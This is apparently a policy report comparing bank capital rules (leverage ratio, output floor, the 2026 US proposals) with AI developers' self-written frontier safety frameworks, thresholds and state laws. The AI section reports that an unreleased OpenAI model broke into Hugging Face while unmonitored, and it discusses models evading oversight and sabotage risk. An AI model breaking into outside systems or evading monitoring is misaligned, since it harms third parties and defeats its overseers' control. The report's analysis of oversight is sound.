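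On its own, though, a leverage ratio favours risky assets. If $100 of government bonds and $100 of company loans both require $3 of capital, a bank earns a better return on its capital from the loans. Combining the leverage ratio with a risk-based requirement reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The bank with $100 of government bonds could sell half of them and lend the $50 to companies. Its RWA would rise from zero to $50 and its risk-based requirement to $3, which it already holds to meet the leverage ratio. The bank can therefore take more risk without adding capital until its average risk weight reaches 50%.

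American regulators used this argument in November 2025, when they relaxed the leverage rule for the largest banks. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) says the change should reduce banks' disincentives to do low-risk business, such as trading US government bonds. A memo by Federal Reserve staff adds that the leverage ratio should generally be a backstop to the risk-based rules rather than "a regularly binding constraint". The new rule matches the design the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, setting the extra leverage requirement for these banks at half of one version of their capital surcharge for systemic importance. A bank with a surcharge of 2% would need a leverage ratio of 4%.

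A backstop matters most when the main rule weakens. If the leverage ratio requires $4 of capital and the risk-based rule requires $5, cutting the risk-based requirement to $3 lowers the capital the bank must hold by only $1, because the leverage ratio still requires $4. If regulators first lower the leverage requirement to $3, the same cut lowers it by $2.

### Simple rules and risk-sensitive rules

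In *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 conference paper, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England went further and asked whether simple rules measure risk better. Among about 100 large international banks just before the crisis, a plain leverage ratio did better than the risk-weighted ratio at separating those that later failed from those that survived. Haldane and Madouros argue that a rule with many risk weights needs a lot of data to get them right, and severe banking crises are rare, so a complicated rule can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

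The result weakens the case for risk weights but provides little evidence about internal models. Before the crisis, most of those banks' official ratios still rested on Basel I's broad loan categories, so the leverage ratio beat only a crude set of weights. Few countries had a leverage requirement then, so most banks had little reason to manipulate the ratio, and it may predict failure less well once regulators enforce it. Banks will work around a leverage ratio too, as they did when conduits issued expected loss notes to stay off US balance sheets.

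Hinterschweiger and colleagues, also at the Bank of England, preferred to combine risk-based requirements with a leverage ratio. The leverage ratio then constrains a bank that lowers its risk weights, while the risk-based rule constrains one that buys riskier assets. This makes the system more complex, because a large bank now has a modelled requirement, a standardised one and a leverage requirement, and may have to plan its business around all three.

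### Objections to the floor

Banks complain most about the output floor's effect on mortgages. In countries where borrowers seldom default and the bank can easily sell the house, banks' models give mortgages very low risk weights, which the banks say reflect real safety. Under the revised standardised approach, an ordinary mortgage for between 60% and 80% of the home's value has a weight of 30%. With the output floor, a bank that held only such mortgages would have a weight of at least 21.75%. The mortgage with a PD of 0.5% in the earlier worked example had a modelled weight of 16%, so its required capital would rise from $1.25 to $1.74 per $100.

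If the probability of default is right, this is a real but small cost. If equity costs the bank ten percentage points a year more than debt, the extra 49 cents of capital costs it about 5 cents a year on each $100 lent. If the bank passed all of that on, the borrower's interest rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points. The leverage ratio already requires a bank that holds only these mortgages to have $3 of Tier 1 capital for each $100 lent, so the floor may add nothing to its requirement.

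Safe mortgages are also hard to identify, because a few good years can make the probability of default look half its true size. Northern Rock's bad debts in 2008, as a share of its mortgage book, would have used up nearly all of the $1.74. That comparison is rough, since some of its loans were much larger relative to the home's value than the example loan and would have had a higher standardised risk weight.

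A more basic objection is that the floor weakens the reward for good modelling. Suppose a bank on its floor can lend to either of two companies without credit ratings, and its model gives one a weight of 40% and the other 120%. The standardised weight for both is 100%, so either loan adds 72.5% of its value to the bank's RWA. The loan to the riskier company earns more interest and requires no more capital. This is a milder form of Basel I's weakness, because a bank that keeps choosing riskier borrowers will eventually push its modelled total above the floor.

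For this reason, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Capital Review* (2022) instead proposed multiplying all IRB results by a larger factor and keeping the floor as a backstop for outliers, so that most banks' requirements would still respond to changes in risk. With a factor of 1.2, risk weights of 16% and 25% become about 19% and 30%, and the safer mortgage still needs less capital. But a multiplier doesn't correct for dishonest reporting, because a bank that reports half its true risk gets half the requirement it would get if it reported accurately, whatever the factor is.

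The objection matters more if the floor binds many banks. According to Basel Committee figures reported in *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, it bound 6% of banks at the end of 2021 and was projected to bind almost a quarter by 2028. If that is about right, most banks will still save capital by improving their models. They also have commercial reasons to measure risk well. Nobody has measured whether the floor leads the banks it does not bind to understate their risk, as Colliard's theory suggests it could.

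### The European phase-in

The Basel Committee first planned to phase in the floor between 2022 and 2027, then delayed the schedule by a year because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Under its *Transitional arrangements*, the floor starts at 50% in 2023 and rises to 72.5% in 2028. Until then, a supervisor may cap the resulting increase in a bank's RWA at 25%. In the committee's example, the cap would keep RWA at $95 billion rather than $101.5 billion.

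The European Union is two years behind that timetable. The table applies its steps to the same example.

| Year | Floor | RWA the bank must use | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | $76 billion | $6.08 billion |
| 2026 | 55% | $77 billion | $6.16 billion |
| 2027 | 60% | $84 billion | $6.72 billion |
| 2028 | 65% | $91 billion | $7.28 billion |
| 2029 | 70% | $98 billion | $7.84 billion |
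| 2030 | 72.5% | $101.5 billion | $8.12 billion |

The output floor has so far had little effect even on a bank whose models cut its risk-weighted assets (RWA) nearly in half. Almost all of the increase in its RWA comes between 2027 and 2030, which helps explain why European banks are lobbying about the floor now.

The EU has also softened the benchmark itself. Most European companies have no credit rating, so their standardised risk weight would normally be 100%. Until the end of 2032, a bank may use 65% when it calculates the floor if its own estimate of the company's PD is no higher than 0.5%. With the floor at its full 72.5%, this cuts the capital that the floor requires on a $100 loan from $5.80 to $3.77. Member states may also allow lower weights for some mortgages, and the EU has made technical concessions for derivatives and securitisations. Arnal and Lannoo note that EU law allows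 extensions of up to four years, so parts of the relief could last until the end of 2036.

The relief for companies without ratings partly defeats the floor's purpose. The floor is meant to be independent of the bank's model, but under the relief the bank's own PD determines whether a loan gets the lower weight. A bank that estimates a PD of 0.6% has an incentive to lower its estimate to 0.5%, and in the German data the low PDs were the least accurate.

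The EU is stricter than Basel in one respect, because it applies the floor to individual banks within a group as well as to the group as a whole. A member state can exempt a subsidiary whose parent is in the same country. But a group with a mortgage bank in one country and a business lender in another may be unable to offset low risk estimates at one with spare room above the floor at the other.

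### Should Europe weaken the floor?

In a 2026 consultation on the competitiveness of EU banks, the European Commission asked whether to prolong the temporary relief or make it permanent, whether to apply the floor only to whole groups, and whether to change the floor's 72.5% level. The European Banking Federation, the industry's main lobby, wanted longer relief, a floor for groups only, a more risk-sensitive calibration and, with less emphasis, a lower percentage. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents large banks active in capital markets, asked for the relief on companies, mortgages and derivatives to become a permanent part of the standardised approach. The Commission published its report on competitiveness in July 2026, and legislative proposals should follow in early 2027.

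Arnal and Lannoo, writing in June for the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, make the fullest case against weakening the floor. They argue that the floor exists to keep capital ratios comparable, and that lowering it would simplify nothing because banks would still have to calculate both totals. Banks have already paid for the systems they need to comply, and reopening the rule would start another round of lobbying and uncertainty. The EU was also among those that pushed hardest for a credible backstop in 2017, so it would find it hard to ask other countries to keep an agreement it had abandoned.

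On the cost of the floor, Arnal and Lannoo cite monitoring by the European Banking Authority, which finds that the sector as a whole needs to raise little extra Tier 1 capital to meet the full EU rules. They also cite the euro area's central banks, which see no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending. The second point is weaker because the central banks include the supervisor whose rules are in dispute. The floor had also barely begun to affect requirements by 2026, so past lending is not evidence of its full effect. As Arnal and Lannoo acknowledge, the effect on a few banks could be large even if the total is small.

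The example of Dexia does not fit the argument well. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed an EU stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue within months. It had financed long-term assets with short-term borrowing and held large amounts of southern European government debt. An output floor would have done little about either problem, because it does not cover funding and the standardised risk weights on those bonds were also very low.

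Arnal and Lannoo are more persuasive about double counting. A supervisor who distrusts a bank's model can demand more capital under Pillar 2. If the floor has already raised the bank's risk-weighted assets for the same reason, the bank must hold extra capital twice for one fault. They want supervisors to explain which risks each Pillar 2 demand covers and drop those that the floor already deals with. They also want to reduce duplicate reporting and make it easier for banks to move capital between EU countries. They suspect that many complaints about lending are really about the loss of arbitrage that some banks had come to count on, though they give no figures for how much of the lobbying this explains.

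In January 2025 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, postponed its version of the Basel III rules by a year to 1 January 2027. It kept 1 January 2030 as the date for full implementation, which shortens the phase-in. It cited uncertainty about American plans as a reason for the delay.

### The American proposal of March 2026

In July 2023, US regulators proposed a version of Basel III that would have raised large banks' requirements substantially. On 19 March 2026, they replaced that plan with three new proposals. One covers the largest and most internationally active banks, another recalculates the surcharge for globally systemically important banks, and a third changes the standardised approach for other banks. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) records an opening statement from that day's meeting that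 credited the post-crisis rules with making banks much more resilient but said some of those rules might need recalibration.

For the largest banks, the plan would abolish internal models for credit risk and operational risk. Banks could still use models for market risk with a supervisor's approval. They would calculate risk-weighted assets once instead of twice, with no output floor. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) adds that the market-risk rules would apply only to banks with at least $5 billion of trading assets and liabilities, up from $1 billion, and that the new calculation would phase in over five years.

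Leaving out the output floor matters little for loans if the regulator sets every risk weight, because there is then no modelled total for the floor to raise. The Basel Committee states explicitly that a country using only standardised approaches complies with the Basel framework. The largest American banks would also lose little by giving up their credit models, since the Collins Amendment already prevents those models from lowering their capital requirements.

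For market risk, by contrast, the proposal would keep internal models. In some cases it would let a bank use the standardised result when that is lower than the model's. The table compares this treatment with Basel III's for a bank whose only risk is market risk, whose trading desks all have approved models, and whose standardised requirement is $100 million.

| Requirement from the bank's model | Under Basel III's full floor | With the standardised result as a cap |
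|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $72.5 million | $40 million |
| $80 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| $130 million | $130 million | $100 million |

Basel III uses the standardised figure as a floor to protect against a model that reports too little risk, whereas using it as a cap protects the bank from a model that reports a lot. A defender of the cap could answer that banks do not have to use models, so without a cap a bank with a high model result might return to the standardised approach and lose the benefits of better measurement. That argument supports a cap but does not justify leaving out the floor, because a bank would have the same incentive to keep a model that saved it up to 27.5% of the standardised figure.

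Trading is a small part of total risk at most diversified banks, and Basel's floor might not apply to them. Arnal and Lannoo see the largest effect at banks that concentrate on trading, where Begley and colleagues also found stronger signs of under-reporting. The desk-level tests that came with expected shortfall would catch some bad models, but only after the exceptions had occurred.

### Barr and Bowman

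Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had led the 2023 plan, voted against all three proposals. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) counts more than 20 material ways in which the plan for large banks is weaker than Basel III, and singles out several, including the missing floor and the cap on market risk. He expects other countries to drop the floor in response, leading to a "race to the bottom". He also wants to keep the double calculation because one method may catch risks the other misses, and because it ensures compliance with the Collins Amendment.

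By his figures, the proposals and planned changes to stress tests would together reduce the largest banks' requirement for common equity, the highest-quality capital, by 4.8%. With the earlier relaxation of the leverage ratio, Tier 1 requirements at the systemically important banks would fall by 6%, or $60 billion. Weakening a backstop like the leverage ratio and then the rule it supports is dangerous because the cuts add up. The leverage change deepens the cut by 0.6 percentage points at the largest bank groups and by 2.3 points at their deposit-taking subsidiaries.

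Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the package in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026). She calls the departures from Basel "modest" and says regulators should ask whether a rule is reasonable and matches risk, rather than whether it copies an international text. She argues that excessive requirements on low-risk activities have driven mortgages and business loans from banks to less regulated firms. She says the largest departure is the removal of credit-risk models, which leaves American banks with higher charges than their foreign competitors.

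Barr's own figures partly support her. The new surcharge would cut common equity requirements by 3.8%, and the market-risk and stress-test changes together would cut requirements by 5.8%. If those figures are comparable, they add up to twice the total cut of 4.8%, so the rest of the package must raise requirements by nearly 5%. Arnal and Lannoo likewise caution that a substantial share of the headline savings comes from the surcharge and the stress tests, which are separate from the output floor. Someone could accept the move away from credit models and still think the package as a whole leaves banks with too little capital.

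Bowman's defence is weakest on the market-risk models, because her statement does not explain why a standardised figure should cap a model's result but not set a floor under it. Barr is more convincing on that point, but less so when he treats the missing floor as a single large defect, since it would restrain few models outside market risk. His concern about supervision also applies to the market-risk models, because they would need approval and monitoring, and he reports that the Federal Reserve has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%.

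Abolishing credit models does not end self-assessment. American law forbids regulators to base risk weights on credit ratings, and the proposal gives better treatment to investment-grade companies whose shares do not trade publicly. Under US capital rules, the bank itself judges whether a borrower is investment grade. This judgement is much cruder than an estimate of the probability of default, and an examiner can check it more easily, but a bank that is short of capital still has a reason to classify borderline borrowers as investment grade. Europe's 65% weight raises the same problem.

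The two systems are also hard to compare for other reasons. The US plan covers only a small group of large banks, while the EU's rules cover all its banks. ECB research suggests that the largest European banks would have faced stricter requirements under the existing US rules than under their own, partly because banks' models have so little effect on requirements under the US rules. Arnal and Lannoo conclude that the US plan is no precedent for lowering the European floor, although it may justify temporary relief for trading. The Commission drafted such relief in April 2026, ahead of new European market-risk requirements due in January 2027.

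On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt final rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). The vote had not taken place by 6 December. According to Gayed, the Federal Reserve had scheduled it for 10 December.

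## How AI developers set their own capability thresholds and safeguards

If the Federal Reserve adopts its March 2026 proposal, the largest American banks will stop using their own models to calculate capital for loans. AI developers have more freedom than banks ever had, because each one writes its own frontier safety framework, including the capability thresholds and safeguards.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting a model's development. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

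### Biological weapons at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy sets out how the company handles help with chemical and biological weapons.

1. Anthropic describes the harm. Someone without specialist training uses Claude to make and release a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
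2. It sets the threshold. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
3. Its staff test the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, they measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how it did on a public set of biology questions.
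4. Specialists on the staff weigh the results and draft a conclusion about the risk.
5. Anthropic applies safeguards that it calls ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. Classifiers, which are AI models that screen requests and answers, block dangerous conversations, though trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the safeguards, and protects the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.
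6. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.
7. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It may remove sensitive passages but must disclose that it has done so, and at least 200 employees see the full text.
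8. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes the new version with a list of changes by the day it takes effect.

Anthropic's policy gives no figure for how much help from a model counts as significant. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices can write a workable plan using only the internet, and 25 out of 100 can when they also use the model. Anthropic's staff have to judge whether that increase crosses the threshold. They also have to judge how well a written plan predicts success in a laboratory, because nobody can run the full experiment.

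The safeguards are easier to test than the threshold, because people can try to break them. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in-house at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached the goal in October, three months early. The company compared an automated system's results with those of reward programmes that had targeted its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison is fairly demanding because the participants had money at stake. But Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed.

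Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but not confidential information.

### Stricter safeguards before proof

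Anthropic has applied the ASL-3 safeguards since 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model crossed the biological-weapons threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards without having established that it did. These safeguards include classifiers, which use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, so a company that wanted only to keep its burden low would have waited for proof.

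Eight days earlier, though, Anthropic had narrowed the security part of ASL-3. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the revision extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is sensible, but the timing is also consistent with Anthropic adjusting its standard to what it could meet by the release date.

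In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra after finding that it might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that further tests had confirmed that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

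### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026, although it had announced a rewrite. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The table lists answers to the first section's four questions for all three companies.

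| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board approval | The company; an internal Safety Advisory Group approves its accounts of possible harms | The company |
| Who measures the risk? | Mainly its own staff | Mainly its own staff | Mainly its own staff |
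| Who checks the measurement? | Colleagues, and outside reviewers in some cases | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| Who decides the consequences? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

All three companies make the final decision themselves. Their written policies differ most clearly on outside checking, though in practice OpenAI has also moved towards it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company.

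A model could cross one of the three similar-sounding thresholds for biological weapons without crossing the others. It would cross OpenAI's "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help novices create a known threat. Anthropic's threshold also refers to deploying the weapon, so a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but not spread it might cross only OpenAI's. Google DeepMind asks instead whether the model would add to expected harm "at severe scale" when people with low to medium resources use it.

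Thresholds also depend on the baseline used to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline stops a developer from arguing that its model adds little to what a rival's model already offers. Anthropic's threshold for novices has no stated baseline, though its threshold for novel weapons refers to the best models of 2023.

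The companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model at the High level, and while the model is still in development at the Critical level. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says version 2 has a more sensible structure but objects that it sets no level of assurance for the safeguards, and so commits the company to little. Two people could agree that a classifier stops 95% of attacks and still disagree about whether that sufficiently minimises the risk.

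### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI changed several rules in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and decided to address it through its terms of use, for example by restricting use of its models in political campaigns. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model it judged high-risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas before it had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. This change was smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

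The more important change lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

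There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because strict safeguards at one company protect fewer people if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model. However, OpenAI itself decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether its own change adds meaningfully to the risk. Two developers with the same clause could also lower their standards in turn, each citing the other's last release.

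### Anthropic's unilateral commitments

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional form of that promise.

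Anthropic reasoned that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now lists the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself separately from those it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists in developing a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. It recommends a tougher standard for the industry, that even a well-funded and well-staffed attacker should be unlikely to steal the model or reliably get round its safeguards. Anthropic says it cannot commit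 to meeting that standard on its own.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. They apply to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
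| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No specific promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two but is not in Anthropic's own table. It describes a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic would still have to publish its risk assessment. If its case for going ahead relied heavily on the risks that other developers were creating anyway, the board and the trust would both have to approve it.

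Anthropic can also pause voluntarily, and a revision in April 2026 made this explicit. It did so on 30 November, when it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is evidence that a company can act cautiously without a rigid rule, but customers, competitors and governments can't tell from it what Anthropic would do next time.

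### Redefined thresholds

Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. In 2025, a model reached the higher threshold for weapons development if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, including by speeding up existing work. Since May 2026, a model has to be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist through the whole process of designing and deploying a new weapon. Anthropic said the revision better matched the danger it had in mind. The new wording is more precise, but it looks harder to meet, because a model that only sped up existing work would no longer qualify.

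The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, the speedup is probably due to AI's own contribution, and the pattern suggests further acceleration. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold a year on some measure, they would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

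In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress at its previous pace. For example, progress might have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools restore the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argued that a steady pace is a reason to expect more of the same rather than a runaway acceleration. That is defensible, but it means AI could account for half of AI progress without triggering the threshold.

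METR, an outside organization, soon questioned how Anthropic had applied its rules. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's assessment of the models it had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

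The review came out on 5 November. Four days later, in the technical report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told prospective shareholders that the company had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and the overall pace of its work, not on what current models had done. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole. The July revision kept Anthropic below the threshold only briefly, and the outcome depended little on any test result that an outsider could check.

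Anthropic had already admitted this difficulty in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold. The company wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that safety would not depend on that judgement alone.

### When a developer misses its own rules

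In October 2024, a year after adopting its policy, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways in which it had not followed the policy's exact terms. It had completed a round of tests three days late and had replaced one set of test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Tests in one area were not designed to show whether the model was a safe distance below the threshold, a distance the policy defined as a sixfold increase in effective computing power.

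Anthropic published these lapses, which is unusual for a company, and judged that none had made its models materially less safe. In response, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, arguing that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. Both reasons may be right, but the changes show that a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed requirement by relaxing it.

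OpenAI had a more serious failure in 2026, when an unreleased model it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. There is no sign that it did so to save money, but even an honest mistake in measuring a model's capabilities matters when that measurement determines which safeguards the model gets.

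Such safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every word or word fragment a model produces, is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing power needed. OpenAI made it compulsory when training its more capable models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. A developer that judged a model to be just below the cut-off would avoid that cost.

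OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its framework because the existing one no longer fitted its models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still working out how to codify its new practices. It wants to build towards safety cases, the structured arguments that aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system is safe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

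### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, turned some of these voluntary practices into duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous models, so the company still chooses them. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

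A law that holds a company to whatever it has written gives the company a reason to promise less. Developers can also keep their legal commitments separate from their better-known policies. Anthropic states that it addresses California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the European rules, but its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for those practices. It may therefore be unclear which of a company's public promises a court would enforce.

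The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to comply. Developers that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one higher than any their model has reached. This prevents them from running out of thresholds as their models improve. But the signatories still choose the levels and decide how much risk is acceptable.

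According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California's SB 53 reflects a concern that acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. Assessing SB 53 after a year, the report calls it a critical first step, but finds that California still needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and must make sure that officials learn enough about serious incidents.

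Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, are more sceptical that governments can verify companies' claims. Under SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, developers send officials confidential summaries of some risk assessments, without the underlying test data. Neither law provides an independent way to check whether the summaries are accurate. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can have the authority to question a company's claims but lack the data and staff to do it.

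SB 53 largely did not settle who checks a developer's work. California addressed this weakness in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 on independent assessment and AB 1405 on AI auditors. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state's attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405 began as a plan for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

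### Models used only inside the company

Most safety rules take effect when a company releases a product, but a developer can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. Kwon and Casper explain why internal use may be riskier than a public release. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions that don't refuse any requests. An internal model may also be able to read and change the company's private code and start training runs for the next model. Customers and outside researchers, who might notice problems in a public model, never see an internal one.

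SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover internal use. A developer must describe how it assesses the resulting catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and send officials a summary every quarter. It must also review its assessments before using a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether it means many users, long hours or heavy reliance on the results.

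Internal models can also change faster than the reports about them. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it a little every day in February while connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be able to do far more. But the company sets its own criteria for what counts as a substantial change, and each day's adjustment may fall short of them. The next quarterly summary might not show these changes.

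Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably applies to most internal models, because it covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But if a model never reaches the market, regulators would mainly receive the company's general framework and reports of serious incidents, because the detailed report on a model's abilities is due when the company places it on the market. One clause suggests that building a model into a working system counts as placing it on the market, which could close much of this gap, but the boundaries remain untested.

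A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would have to know which companies to ask, and the ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model is made available outside the company. New York requires large developers to register, which partly solves the problem of knowing which companies to ask, but registration does not show which models they have.

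Kwon and Casper analyse legal texts as of January 2026, so they cannot show how often developers exploit these gaps. The Hugging Face breach shows that the danger is real, since it involved an unreleased model that OpenAI had misjudged. The companies have partly extended their own rules to fill the gap. Anthropic's rules require it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Each developer still decides when a model has moved from one category to the next.

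### The developers' case

Developers first argue that they have the expertise, since they know how they trained their models, can test versions that nobody else has, and employ many of the people who understand the risks. The Carnegie report accepts that companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and SB 53 assumes the same. The developers' record partly supports this argument. According to GovAI, their early frameworks were good enough for lawmakers in California, New York and the EU to build on. But OpenAI's experts misjudged the model that broke into Hugging Face, and METR reached its own view of Anthropic's models once it had access to the evidence. This suggests that part of the developers' advantage comes from access, which they could share.

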